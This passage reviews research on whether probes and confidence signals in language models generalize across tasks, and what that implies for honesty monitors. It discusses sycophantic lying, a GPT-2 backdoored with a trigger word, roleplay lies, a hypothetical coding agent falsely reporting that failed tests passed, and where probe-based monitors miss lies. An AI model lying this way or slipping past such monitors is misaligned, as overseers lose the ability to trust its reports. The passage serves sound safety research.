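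Because the probe wasn't trained on the dataset it was tested on, this is better evidence that it generalizes than a test of a probe trained on all four datasets would be. But all four consist of short questions or claims about facts and common sense, so the result shows generalization only to similar data. When Azizian and colleagues trained a probe on six tasks that included mathematics and biology, it still did much worse on the seventh than a probe trained on that task.

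P(True), which asks the model whether an answer is true, also does well on these datasets. For Qwen2 7B, it scored 0.95 on SciQ, 0.93 on FEVER and 0.93 on CommonsenseQA, slightly better on average than the jointly trained probe. On TruthfulQA, whose questions are designed to elicit common misconceptions, P(True) scored only 0.48, while a probe trained on that dataset scored 0.93. The joint-training averages exclude TruthfulQA, so they do not show whether a probe trained on other datasets would detect misconceptions.

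As in Liu and colleagues' study, the models read answers supplied by the datasets. When Qwen2 7B instead judged answers it had chosen itself, the detector's score on CommonsenseQA fell from 0.957 to 0.688. Each score comes from about 200 questions, but the drop fits Kadavath and colleagues' finding that models have more trouble with their own errors than with other models'.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, tested this step from statements to a model's own answers on a held-out task. They trained probes on simple true and false statements, such as claims about cities, then applied one to answers that Llama 3.1 8B had written to TriviaQA questions. The probe accepted 80% of the answers, and 64% of those were right, compared with 55% of all answers. These figures imply that it accepted about 93% of the right answers and about 65% of the wrong ones, so the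 direction carried over to the new task but would filter out only a minority of errors.

### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

The most detailed study of how general these directions are is by Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They propose that a model has directions of every degree of generality at once, some shared by all kinds of truth, some by a few and some by only one. To test this, they built sets of true and false statements of five types:

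- **Definitional:** a triangle has three sides.
- **Empirical:** water boils at 100°C at sea level.
- **Logical:** if A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C.
- **Fictional:** Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor.
- **Ethical:** a description of an action, followed by a verdict on whether it was wrong.

In Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on any one of these types scored above 0.95 on new statements of the same type and transferred well to the other four. The probes also transferred to some older tests of deception, in which a model lies about insider trading, plays a dishonest role or deliberately underperforms.

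They failed on two new datasets, with AUROCs of about 0.55. The first concerned sycophantic lying, where a model gives up its own answer to agree with a user. Ying and colleagues asked the model multiple-choice questions on science, mathematics and medicine and recorded its answers. They then asked again as a user who claimed expertise, such as a PhD in mathematics, and preferred a particular answer. If the model had chosen A but switched to D because the user preferred D, they counted the new answer as a lie. In the matching honest case, the same user asked the same question but preferred A, and the model kept its answer.

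The model can switch answers without lying, though. A mathematician's opinion is evidence, so the model may have come to represent D as the right answer. A truth probe would then be correct to score D as true, and some of its apparent errors on this dataset would be errors in the labels. To get clearer examples of lying, Ying and colleagues kept only cases in which the model had been confident at first, or only those in which its first answer had been right. The results were similar, but neither filter rules out a change in which answer the model represents as right.

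In the second dataset, the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, and true or false statements followed. Since the user now expected falsehoods, Ying and colleagues labelled the true statements as lies. A probe that tracked literal truth would get nearly every pair the wrong way round and score close to 0. The score of about 0.55 means the probes tracked neither literal truth nor the user's expectations in this setting. However, under Ren and colleagues' definition, a lie must differ from the model's belief, so these true statements are not lies.

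A probe trained on all the datasets, including these two, did about as well on each one as the best single-dataset probe. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general direction exists even though training on one domain fails to find it. The tested domains were all in the training mix, so the result does not show that this direction would catch a new kind of lie. Ying and colleagues advise training on the most varied data available without assuming that it covers everything.

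The general direction also cannot just mean "true", because its training data labeled true statements honest in one setting and dishonest in another. A linear probe can fit both sets of labels by combining cues that matter in different contexts, just as the diagonal in the first drawing combines two unrelated numbers.

Ying and colleagues also compared models before and after post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant. Probes trained on the four non-ethical types scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in both the 70-billion and 8-billion-parameter Llama models before post-training, and 0.62 and 0.59 respectively afterwards. The researchers suggest that post-training makes models represent sycophantic lies less like other falsehoods, and that this may help explain why assistants are more sycophantic. The first claim has some support, although in two Qwen models the change appeared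 only when the researchers fitted the probes with a stronger penalty. The second claim is a guess, since post-training could change both the representations and the behaviour without one causing the other.

### An angle that takes the data into account

Ying and colleagues found that the ordinary cosine between two probes poorly predicts how well one will work on the other's data, explaining 56% of the variation in transfer in their main results. Most of the cosines were near zero, even for pairs such as definitional and empirical truth, where transfer was almost perfect at 0.99.

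The ordinary cosine treats all 8,192 numbers in the hidden state equally. But the hidden states in this study varied mainly along fewer than 100 directions. Two probes may have very different weights in the thousands of directions where almost nothing varies, which lowers their cosine without affecting their scores. Ying and colleagues therefore weighted the cosine by the data:

cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / (√(aᵀΣa) × √(bᵀΣb))

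Here a and b are the two probes' weights, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data, which records how much each number in the hidden state varies and how each pair varies together. The top of the fraction is the covariance between the two probes' scores, and the terms under the square roots are the variances of those scores. The weighted cosine is therefore the correlation between the two probes' scores on the same test data.

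Two probes that read different numbers have an ordinary cosine of 0, but their weighted cosine is 1 if those numbers always rise and fall together.

The weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in transfer, which is less surprising given that the target task's own probe was nearly perfect in these datasets. Its scores are almost a substitute for the correct labels, so another probe whose scores correlate with them will also rank the answers well. The formula is more useful for explaining transfer than for predicting it, because it requires a probe already trained on the target task, and anyone with enough labelled examples to train one could measure the old probe's AUROC directly.

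The formula still helps judge older claims based on ordinary cosines, such as Azizian and colleagues' view that each task has its own direction. It doesn't affect their transfer results, because AUROC measures performance directly.

It also helps explain an odd result in *The Confidence Manifold*. Probes trained on TruthfulQA had AUROCs of 0.18 to 0.47 on HaluEval, a set of correct and fabricated answers. The paper attributes this to nearly perpendicular directions, with an absolute cosine of 0.08. But if perpendicular directions meant unrelated scores, the AUROC would be about 0.5. At 0.18, the probe ranked most pairs in the wrong order, so its scores must have been negatively related to those of HaluEval's own probe, which the ordinary cosine did not show.

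### Removing the general directions

Researchers can separate shared directions from task-specific ones by erasing a direction from the hidden states and seeing what remains. If v is a direction of length 1, they replace each hidden state h with h − (h·v)v, which sets its position along v to zero and leaves everything perpendicular to v unchanged. In the first drawing, erasing the diagonal moves the correct trivia answers from (2, 0) to (1, −1) and the correct arithmetic answers from (0, 2) to (−1, 1). The shared probe then stops working, but each task can still have its own probe.

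Ying and colleagues applied this idea in two stages:

1. They trained a probe on all domains together, erased its direction, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated this until they had five general directions. They then erased directions shared by smaller groups of domains in the same way.
2. They trained probes on each domain separately, using only what remained.

The first general direction's accuracy ranged from 85% on logical statements to 100% on insider-trading cases, and the next four also worked well across domains. With the shared directions removed, the probes for single domains were still accurate on their own domain but mostly near chance on the others. The model therefore has both general and domain-specific directions, and more than one of them is general.

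This procedure would also find a "general" direction in the first drawing, where all the signals are separate, so its success alone does not show that a shared signal exists. Probes trained on only one of the five truth types also worked on the others, which is stronger evidence because separate signals could not explain it.

Ying and colleagues used another method, LEACE, to look for directions shared by only some domains. LEACE removes everything a linear probe could use to read a chosen property, while changing the hidden states as little as possible. They erased one truth type at a time, then trained new probes on the others. The new probes still worked perfectly on their own types. But for some types whose probes had transferred everywhere before the erasure, the new probes transferred well to certain domains and failed completely on others. If all domains shared only one direction,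 erasing it for one type would have made the probes for the other types fail too. In a model they fitted to these results, directions shared by three to six domains had the largest role.

*The Confidence Manifold* erased the correctness signal from five models, and AUROCs fell to between 0.48 and 0.51. The signal could still have occupied several directions, because for a property with only two values, a well-chosen erasure of a single direction always defeats linear probes, however many directions carried the information. When the study instead removed one trained probe's direction after another, the three larger models still had AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.75 after 32 rounds.

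These experiments measured only what a probe could read after erasure, not whether the model became worse at judging its own answers, so they don't establish that erasure is the precise lesion that brain research lacks, though it looks like one.

### Does the model use the general direction?

Steering, which means adding a direction to the hidden states while the model runs, comes closer to testing use. Ying and colleagues tried it with Llama 3.1 8B on 1,024 factual questions from SimpleQA. They compared each correct answer with the answer to a different question of the same type, such as another person's name, and measured

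log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer).

The 14 domain-specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, which made the correct answer about 5% more likely relative to the wrong one. The general direction lowered it by 0.07, which made the correct answer about 7% less likely relative to the wrong one. These effects were small. They were largest on questions where the model already strongly favoured the correct answer, and steering did very little on questions where it favoured the wrong one.

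Ying and colleagues suggest that a model may encode general truth directions without using them to produce its answers. If so, a probe could read these directions for monitoring, but pushing the model along them would not make its answers more truthful.

Adding the general direction changed the output by at least as much as adding the specific directions did on average. This does not fit the simplest version of the idea, in which the model ignores the general direction. Adding it raised the probability of both answers, and raised that of the wrong answer more. We would need to compare it with random directions to know whether the effect was more than a general disturbance.

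A better explanation is that the general direction is a mixture. It had to fit both factual statements and sycophantic lies, while SimpleQA tests only facts. The direction specific to sycophancy hurt performance even more than the general one. If the general direction contains a helpful factual part and a harmful sycophantic part, pushing along it applies both. Ying and colleagues also consider that the probe may have found a sum of specific directions, and that only the individual directions affect the output.

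Steering a model with a direction learned from the same task can work. *The Confidence Manifold* trained a direction on 200 TruthfulQA questions and tested it on the remaining 617. Qwen2 7B had an error rate of 52% when steered towards "correct" and 61% when steered towards "incorrect", while a random direction and a perpendicular one changed the rate by less than one point. Across six models, the effect ranged from 2.8 to 10 points. The study graded answers by counting the words they shared with known right and wrong answers, a crude method, and did not test the direction on another dataset.

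Neither experiment settles whether models use a general signal to monitor themselves, because both measured the model's answers. A signal that a model uses only to check a finished answer, like the one behind Gemma's verdicts, might have little effect on which answer it writes. To test self-monitoring, researchers would have to steer along the general direction and see whether the model's confidence ratings or verdicts changed on several tasks.

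### Depth and difficulty

Whether a direction looks general also depends on the layer. Poulis and colleagues trained probes in Llama 3.1 8B on their simple factual statements and tested them on negated ones, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". From layer 4 onwards, the probes were almost perfect on the simple statements. But between layers 4 and 10, their AUROC on negated statements was close to 0, because they scored true ones as false and false ones as true. In the middle layers, probes trained the same way worked on both.

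A model can contain one direction that tracks truth in every statement and another that tracks truth in ordinary statements but reverses in negated ones. At layer 7, the reversing direction accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and the general one for about 10%, so a probe trained on ordinary statements mostly learned the reversing direction. At layer 12, each accounted for about a third, and in later layers the general direction accounted for the larger share. Looking only at layer 7 would therefore suggest that the model has no common representation of truth, even though later layers show one.

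The choice of layer may also affect comparisons between models. Bao and colleagues trained probes on ordinary statements about six topics and tested them on negated ones, counting any AUROC above 0.5 as a success. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama 2 7B, worked on four in Llama 3.1 8B and worked on all six in Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. Bao and colleagues conclude that only more capable models represent truth consistently. But they probed Llama 3.1 8B at around layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions still about equally strong, so probes at a later layer might have done better.

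Difficulty limits transfer more firmly. Poulis and colleagues used only statements about the locations of cities and increased the number of steps needed to check them. Probes trained on single facts transferred to negations and to pairs of facts joined by "and", but not to statements that require counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities.

A probe trained on a counting task with two cities scored only 0.57 on lists of five, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on those lists. So a readable signal existed, but the two-city probe had learned the wrong direction for it. The two tasks may have less in common than they seem to, because with only two cities the model can check each one without keeping a count.

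In arithmetic, transfer can also fail because a linear probe finds little signal in the target task. Probes trained on sums with one operation worked well on new one-operation sums, but did worse with two operations and worse still with three. A probe trained on two operations scored below 0.65 on three. Even a probe trained on three operations scored only 0.59 on them when the prompt asked whether the sum was correct, so no direction could have transferred well there. The model may not have computed the answer by the time it finished processing the sum.

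Longer statements were also harder in these datasets, so length may explain part of the decline. Still, Ying and colleagues' five types are mostly short, simple statements, and the good transfer between them may not extend to claims that take several steps to check.

### What wording alone can predict

A probe can also look general because true and false statements differ in wording in the same way across datasets. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, tested this for a well-known set of truth probes by training predictors on short sequences of characters and words from each statement, without access to a model's hidden states.

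On most of the datasets, these predictors did about as well as guessing. But they classified 97% to 99% of statements correctly on two datasets about which of two numbers is larger. The wording in those two datasets predicts the answer, since a claim that one number is "larger than" another is more likely to be true if it starts with "ninety". We would learn little about the model from a probe trained and tested on them.

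Transfer to a new subject was a much better test. Garg's wording predictor, trained on the two number datasets, got 49% right on Spanish–English translations, while the published probes got 97%. When trained on statements about cities and tested on negated translations, the wording predictor got 50% and the probes got 96% to 99%. So the wording cues available to Garg's predictors don't explain how these probes transferred between subjects.

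The same check would help with the other studies. In *The Confidence Manifold*, probing the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) gave an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval after training on that dataset, but only 0.58 on science questions. A model this weak is unlikely to encode which HaluEval answers are right, so the probe was probably detecting something about how the fabricated ones were written.

Ying and colleagues' statements may contain a similar cue. A language model turned true statements into false ones, sometimes by adding "not" and sometimes by changing a number or a name. If "not" appears more often in false statements of the definitional, empirical, logical and fictional types, a probe could use it to transfer among all four. That is unlikely to explain all of the transfer, because the probes also transferred to the ethical statements, where "This is not wrong" is true of some actions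 and false of others. Training a predictor only on the wording of one type and testing it on the rest would show how much of the transfer wording leaves unexplained.

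## How self-monitoring varies between models, subjects and kinds of training

Probes need a model's hidden states, which companies rarely share for their strongest models. Researchers can ask almost any model how confident it is, so studies of confidence cover many more models. These studies can test whether models that judge their answers well on one task also do so on others, and whether training on one task improves that judgment on other tasks.

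### Confidence is more informative in some subjects

In his TriviaQA study of four open models, Cacioli also compared subjects. The table shows normalised meta-I, the share of the uncertainty about correctness that a model's token probabilities remove:

| Subject | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B base | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pop culture and entertainment | 0.345 | 0.303 | 0.331 | 0.275 |
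| Sports | 0.350 | 0.213 | 0.269 | 0.127 |
| Arts and literature | 0.314 | 0.213 | 0.324 | 0.191 |
| History and politics | 0.244 | 0.192 | 0.297 | 0.143 |
| Geography | 0.241 | 0.184 | 0.284 | 0.084 |
| Science and technology | 0.140 | 0.148 | 0.256 | 0.079 |

Gemma's confidence removed 3.5 times as much uncertainty in pop culture as in science. The ratio was only 1.3 for the base version of Llama. Science came last in all four models, but they all answered the same questions, so a quirk of the science questions could have affected every model.

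Before Cacioli corrected the faulty grades, Gemma's weakest subject was geography. The corrected scores for geography and science differ by only 0.005, so their order matters little. But the change shows that a subject profile depends on the grader as well as the model. If correct answers in one subject tend to be long sentences, a grading program that rejects long answers will distort that subject's score. The improved program still rejects some correct answers, so the profile could change again.

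Raising the temperature made all four models less accurate, but in three of them confidence stayed about as informative. Between temperatures of 0.3 and 1.0, normalised meta-I varied by only 0.009 in Mistral, 0.016 in Llama Instruct and 0.027 in Gemma. In the base version of Llama, it varied by 0.103. That model's confidence became more informative, possibly because a higher temperature makes a model pick unlikely tokens more often, and the resulting errors are easy to detect from token probabilities.

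*The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026), a much larger survey, used stated confidence instead. It tested 33 models on 1,500 MMLU questions, 250 from each of six groups of subjects, and had them rate their confidence from 0 to 100. The average AUROC was highest for applied subjects such as law and medicine (0.750) and lowest for natural science (0.662) and formal reasoning (0.655). Models also got applied questions wrong most often, so easier questions don't explain the higher AUROC.

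The averages are more reliable than the profiles of individual models. When Cacioli randomly split each model's questions into halves, the two profiles typically correlated at only 0.16, mainly because the models made too few errors. Half of the 198 combinations of model and subject group had 20 or fewer.

A data-processing error also affected this study. The program that extracted confidence ratings entered 50 whenever it couldn't find one, which happened for 980 of the 1,500 answers from GPT-oss-120B. In the first version of the study, this model appeared to have an unusual failure of self-monitoring, with an AUROC of 0.530. Without the default ratings, its AUROC was 0.800.

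A single monitor could do worse in science than in other subjects because the available clues are less useful there. So even a reliable difference between subjects would not show that models monitor each one separately. We have to compare models to find out whether those that are better at monitoring themselves in one subject are also better in others.

### Six tasks and a chance to withdraw

Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, gave 20 models 524 questions in six tracks, most of them adapted from experiments in psychology:

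| Track | Questions | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | 98 | Applies a pattern in the meanings of made-up words to a new object |
| Metacognition | 90 | Judges claims true or false and rates its confidence |
| Social cognition | 116 | Works out what a speaker implies or what someone wrongly believes |
| Attention | 60 | Interprets an ambiguous passage after context that favours one reading |
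| Executive function | 88 | Compares quantities, such as 0.000999 and 0.00100 |
| Prospective regulation | 72 | Chooses whether to answer, ask for a hint or decline |

After each answer, the models said whether they would keep or withdraw it, and whether they would bet on it being right. The main measure of monitoring is how much more often a model withdraws wrong answers than right ones. Overall scores on the battery, which mostly reflect accuracy, ranged from 0.594 for Gemma 3 1B to 0.943 for Gemini 3 Flash.

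The difference in withdrawal rates, averaged over the first five tracks, ranged from −1 percentage point for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 39 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Five models, four of them Gemini models, kept nearly all their answers. DeepSeek-R1 withdrew over 90% of its answers, though nearly all of them were right.

Many models also seemed to monitor themselves well on some tracks and badly on others. Sonnet's difference in withdrawal rates was 8 points in learning and 93 in executive function. But Sonnet got about 86 of the 88 executive-function questions right, so the 93-point difference depends on how it treated about two wrong answers. Cacioli also found a scoring error after publishing these results, which is another reason not to rely on individual values.

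He suggests that monitoring and regulation are separable. Across the 20 models, the difference in withdrawal rates correlated only weakly with how often a model answered directly in the last track (0.17, with an interval from −0.29 to 0.57). Sonnet had the best monitoring score but answered 99% of the questions in that track without asking for a hint.

This is weak evidence of a separation. In the last track, a correct answer earned full credit without a hint and half credit with one, while declining earned a quarter. A model that expects to be right more than half the time should always answer directly, as Sonnet nearly did. Also, the difference in withdrawal rates measures sensitivity, while the share of direct answers measures overall willingness to answer. Psychologists would not expect these to correlate strongly even if one process controlled both.

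### Using models as the participants

Researchers could repeat the human correlation test by treating each model as a participant. This would test whether self-monitoring is one skill in the sense psychologists usually mean, but not whether one process or one direction in the hidden states produces it.

The small number of independent models seriously limits what correlations across models can show. Models from one company often share data and training methods, so adding another version of Claude to a study adds much less information than adding another person to a study of people. *The Metacognitive Probe* (Oliveira, 2026) tested eight models and estimated that they represent only about five separate lines of training. With eight independent models, a correlation must exceed about 0.71 to be statistically significant, and with five it must exceed 0.88.

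General capability is another problem, because better models tend to be better at everything. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* analysed results from many benchmarks and found that a single component captured about half the variation. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, suggests that models may have one underlying ability, or that developers may work on many unrelated abilities at once. Either would produce much the same scores. Self-monitoring scores could correlate across models for either reason.

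Greater capability can also raise AUROC without improving self-monitoring. In the atlas, AUROC rose from 0.565 for Gemma 3 27B to 0.771 for Gemma 4 31B, mainly because the newer model correctly answered 83% of the questions that the older one had got wrong with high confidence. On the errors that remained, confidence fell by less than 3 points. AUROC also rose between Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, from 0.708 to 0.798, but in that case confidence on the remaining errors fell by about 8 points, which does look like better monitoring.

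The atlas comes closest to the human test. Across models, the average correlation between scores on individual MMLU subjects was only 0.17, but each subject had few questions, so noise would hide most of a real correlation. Subjects in the same group correlated no more strongly than subjects in different groups, which is no evidence for separate skills in areas such as science and the humanities, at least as the atlas divides them.

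Scores for the six subject groups are less noisy, and the published AUROCs imply that they correlate at about 0.55 on average. The four Gemma 3 models were close to chance in most groups. Without them, the average falls to about 0.30, and without the eight Claude models, which mostly did well, it falls to about 0.18. The first figure therefore depends heavily on two families of models, but the lower figures don't show that it is false, because dropping models from both ends of the range would weaken almost any correlation. Unlike M-ratio, which is used in studies of people, none of these figures adjusts for accuracy.

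Correlations between different ways of expressing confidence look weaker still. Cacioli found a rank correlation of zero between AUROCs on the atlas and the battery for the 20 models that took both. Three Gemma 3 models withdrew their errors selectively on the battery, but their stated confidence on MMLU had AUROCs of just 0.50 to 0.57. DeepSeek-R1's withdrawals were nearly useless, but its stated confidence scored 0.77. With only 20 models, a true correlation of 0.4 could easily appear as zero. The two tests also used different questions, which may partly explain the mismatch.

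Oliveira found a similar mismatch within one model. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best score of the eight models he tested on a task with 24 numerical questions, where its confidence correlated with its accuracy at 0.55. It had the worst score on 12 factual questions, because it rated its confidence at 100 on eleven and 95 on the other but got only eight right. The first task used a scale from 1 to 10 and the second a scale from 0 to 100, so Flash may just use the two scales differently.

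Researchers have used factor analysis to compare people's self-monitoring across tasks, but no one seems to have published a similar analysis of models. Oliveira ran a related analysis on his five tasks, but he calls it severely underpowered, and two of the tasks did not measure confidence.

*LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (Moran and Whiting, 2026) uses factor analysis to test whether models agree about which questions they can answer. Moran and Whiting asked 20 models to say yes or no to whether they could answer each question from six benchmarks before attempting it. On general-knowledge questions, a single factor accounted for about 55% of the variation in these judgements. The models seemed to share a sense of which questions were hard and to differ mainly in how readily they said yes. Mazancieux and colleagues proposed a similar sense of difficulty as the common component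 in people.

Moran and Whiting then tested whether the judgements contained any knowledge specific to each model. If they did, a model that said it could answer a question should have done better on it than a model that said it couldn't. On general knowledge, this relationship was very weak (a rank correlation of 0.04) and vanished when they compared models of similar accuracy. It persisted only in mathematics, where reasoning models often solved the problem while deciding whether they could. The models judged the questions before answering, so the study does not test whether they can evaluate a finished answer. A single yes or no could also miss small differences, like those that Ashuach and colleagues found in hidden states.

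Overall confidence was more consistent, as it is in people. Models that often said yes to one kind of question also tended to say yes to others, with a median correlation of about 0.5. Some comparisons were between differently worded questions about the same benchmark, which probably raised the correlation.

### Training a model to state its confidence

Researchers can study the effects of training despite the shortage of independent models, because they can compare the same model before and after. Steyvers and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.1 70B on exam questions (MMLU-Pro), school mathematics (GSM8K) and trivia, with confidence targets based on how consistently each model answered. They then tested the models on new questions from these datasets and on three datasets not used in training, which covered common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), medicine (MetaMedQA) and law (LegalBench).

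Before training, GPT-4.1 mini's stated confidence barely distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones on exam questions and mathematics, with AUROCs of 0.52 and 0.53. After training on each subject, these rose to 0.68 and 0.76, and the AUROC on trivia rose from 0.75 to 0.83. Accuracy hardly changed, so better task performance cannot explain the gains. Training on all three subjects together also raised AUROC on held-out subjects, but only by about 0.05 on average.

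Training on a single subject transferred less reliably. Training GPT-4.1 mini on mathematics raised its AUROC on exam questions from 0.52 to 0.62 but lowered it on trivia from 0.75 to 0.71. Training on a variety of subjects therefore seems to help transfer, as training on several datasets did for probes.

Steyvers and colleagues also trained the models to say which of two questions they were more confident of answering correctly, and then answer both. They trained separate versions on rating one answer, on comparing two questions, and on both tasks. The table averages the results over the three held-out datasets. Ratings are graded by whether the answer was right, and comparisons by whether the model chose the question that it answered more consistently when asked repeatedly.

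| Training | GPT-4.1 mini, rating | GPT-4.1 mini, comparing | Llama 3.1 70B, rating | Llama 3.1 70B, comparing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Rating only | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Comparing only | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Both | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.66 |

Training either model on only ratings or only comparisons did not improve the other kind of judgement. Training on both improved both in GPT-4.1 mini, more than training on either one alone. In Llama, training on both improved ratings, but comparisons were slightly worse than after training on comparisons alone.

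Steyvers and colleagues conclude that models learn rating and comparing as separate routines, and that joint training encourages them to share a representation of uncertainty. The first conclusion fits the results, but the two tasks also gave the model different information. The model rated its confidence after writing an answer but compared two questions before answering either, so only the rating could use an evaluation of the finished answer, like the one Kumaran and colleagues found in Gemma. This difference might prevent transfer between the tasks even if the model has only one routine for judging uncertainty.

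The second conclusion is less certain because the jointly trained models also saw more examples. A model trained on an equally large set of ratings would have shown whether the mixture mattered. The study also did not test whether the models' internal representations changed. Self-monitoring is partly one skill in the sense that training on some subjects helps with others, though much less than training on those subjects directly.

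### Weak subjects and smaller number formats

If a model monitors itself badly in one subject, training on that subject might help. *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (Cacioli, 2026) tested this on Llama 3 8B Instruct in science, which an earlier analysis had found to be the model's weakest subject. The model was trained on 651 examples to be more confident in its correct answers. Its meta-d' in science was then 0.04 lower than after the same amount of training on all subjects, with an interval for the difference from −0.46 to 0.42. The experiment was too imprecise to show whether targeted training works.

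The training did change the model's confidence. In science, the gap in average log-probability between right and wrong answers doubled, from 0.076 to 0.152. But when Cacioli trained another copy on geography, its gap in science also grew, to 0.133, while its gap in geography rose only from 0.106 to 0.115. The effect on confidence was therefore not specific to the training subject. Training can widen the gap by spreading out all the scores without ranking right answers any higher, so this is not evidence that error detection transferred.

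Cacioli had identified the weak subject in a quantised version of the model but tested the training in a 16-bit version. Quantisation stores a model's weights with fewer bits, in this case about five each, so that the model needs less memory. When he ran both versions of the untrained model on the same 3,000 trivia questions, the subject profiles looked very different:

| Subject | M-ratio, quantised | M-ratio, 16-bit | AUROC, quantised | AUROC, 16-bit |
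|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arts | 0.61 | 1.54 | 0.710 | 0.680 |
| History | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.669 | 0.672 |
| Geography | 1.21 | 0.80 | 0.629 | 0.668 |
| Science | 1.35 | 1.44 | 0.619 | 0.643 |

Arts moved from the worst-monitored subject to the best in the M-ratio ranking, while the AUROC ranking of subjects stayed the same. Cacioli attributes the change in the M-ratio ranking to shifts in d', the denominator of M-ratio.

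M-ratio is probably the wrong measure for these data, because the questions had free-form answers and every d' was below 0.9. Judging by the AUROCs, quantisation seems to have had little effect on the model's self-monitoring, although the gap between the best and worst subjects shrank from 0.091 to 0.037. At these sample sizes, each AUROC has a standard error of about 0.02, so the top three subjects in the 16-bit version are practically tied. The comparison covers just one model and one type of quantisation, so anyone who relies on a subject profile should measure it on the exact version they use.

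## What each answer means for monitoring honesty at scale

A company that runs a language model for millions of people cannot read everything the model writes. A probe could pick out the statements that deserve a closer look, but researchers have to train it on labelled examples, and they can only label what they can check. They can look up a trivia answer or redo a sum, but they cannot easily check a model's claim that a large program has no security holes or that a plan is the best available. People most need a monitor for claims like these, because they are unlikely to notice when one is false.

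If a single signal marks falsehoods on every task, researchers can train a probe for it on trivia and arithmetic, then use that probe on claims that nobody can check. If each kind of task has its own signal, a probe trained on trivia won't work on security reviews, and nobody has the labels needed to train one for them.

### From tasks people can check to tasks they cannot

"Eliciting latent knowledge" is the problem of finding out what a model knows when its output may not show it. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) distinguishes between claims whose truth depends on the conversation, on the model's hidden state, and on its whole computation, such as claims about what it plans to do. People can reliably label only the first kind, but overseers mostly want to know about plans and intentions.

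Denamganaï also argues that a monitor with access to hidden states can outperform a text monitor only on claims that the text does not settle. This holds if the text monitor misses nothing. A real one can overlook evidence in a long transcript, so a probe may also help on claims that the text does settle.

Even if a general signal exists, a probe trained on simple facts might not find it. On simple facts, what the model represents as true nearly always matches what a person would judge to be true, so a probe could learn either property and score equally well, however many simple facts it is trained on. The two properties differ on claims that people get wrong or cannot assess.

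Testing has a similar limit. Researchers can compute an AUROC only for tasks that someone can label, so good results on held-out tasks are indirect evidence about tasks that nobody can check. Tasks that nobody can check also tend to be harder, and Poulis and colleagues' probes for simple facts already failed on statements that required counting. A partial solution is to train a model to keep a secret, so that researchers know what it is hiding even though the conversation doesn't reveal it.

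### A false statement and the model's own verdict

Suppose a coding agent runs a program's tests, sees three failures and reports that every test passed. It also reports that the program handles dates correctly, but the date handling has a bug that no test caught. An honesty monitor should flag only the report about the tests, because the agent had no sign of the bug.

To tell these cases apart, a monitor needs both the statement and the model's own judgment of whether it is true. A correctness signal may reveal that judgment, but it may also mark errors that the model does not represent as errors. In Kumaran and colleagues' study, Gemma accepted 68% of its own wrong trivia answers, and an honesty monitor should leave most of those unflagged. A correctness signal can also miss a lie that happens to be true, as in the poverty-rate example.

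Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, an October 2026 study, define a knowing falsehood as a statement that the model believes is false. They accept three kinds of evidence for a belief:

- The conversation clearly supports it, as the failed tests do in the example.
- The model states it when nothing pushes it to say otherwise.
- The model could not have done well in training without learning it.

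The definition excludes statements that are true but misleading, so a monitor built on it could miss an agent that mentions only the tests that passed.

In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) tried to separate lies from sincere errors in small models. One copy of GPT-2 learned to give wrong answers when a trigger word appeared and correct answers otherwise. Another learned only the wrong answers. Nyoma measured how much of the structure in the hidden states lay outside their eight strongest patterns. This share was more than twice as high in the copy with the trigger, although both gave the same wrong answers. However, the trigger also made the prompt longer, and the measure rises with length.

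In Phi-3-mini, the same measure perfectly separated lies told in a roleplay from the model's sincere errors. In the smallest Qwen model, sincere errors also raised the measure, so a monitor based on it could mistake uncertainty for lying.

### What happens to the flags on an unfamiliar task

The following numbers are invented. Suppose a model makes a million statements, 2% of them knowingly false, and the monitor flags 1% of the honest ones. It catches 80% of the falsehoods on familiar tasks but only 10% on an unfamiliar one:

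| | Familiar tasks | Unfamiliar task |
|---|---|---|
| Falsehoods flagged | 16,000 | 2,000 |
| Honest statements flagged | 9,800 | 9,800 |
| Share of flags that are right | 62% | 17% |
| Falsehoods missed | 4,000 | 18,000 |

On the unfamiliar task, the number of flags falls from 25,800 to 11,800. Someone who watched only that number might conclude that the model had become more honest. The false-alarm rate may not stay at 1% either. If it rose to 5%, only about 4% of the flags would be right.

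An AUROC can hide these differences because it summarizes performance across all thresholds, while a monitor that checks a million statements can use only thresholds with very few false alarms.

### Three designs and what they cost

The best design for a monitor depends on how general the signal is:

| If the signal is | Design | Labels needed | Running cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
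| General | One probe for everything | One set, from tasks that people can check | One small probe | The probe learned something specific to its training data, and nobody notices when it stops working |
| Task-bound | One probe per task, plus a check for unfamiliar inputs | A set for every task | Many small probes, the check, and people or another monitor to review unfamiliar inputs | No probe exists for tasks that nobody can label, and the check may overlook a new kind of lie |
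| Partly general | One probe trained on varied data and tested on held-out tasks | A large set from many tasks, with some tasks kept for testing | One probe, possibly a larger one | Real use differs from the held-out tasks more than those differ from the training data |

The probes add little computation. Qwen3.5-397B uses about 17 billion parameters to process each token. Hollinsworth and colleagues' linear probes for it have 24,582 parameters in total, and their largest probe has 7.3 million. Even a hundred sets of the linear probes would have only about 2.5 million parameters.

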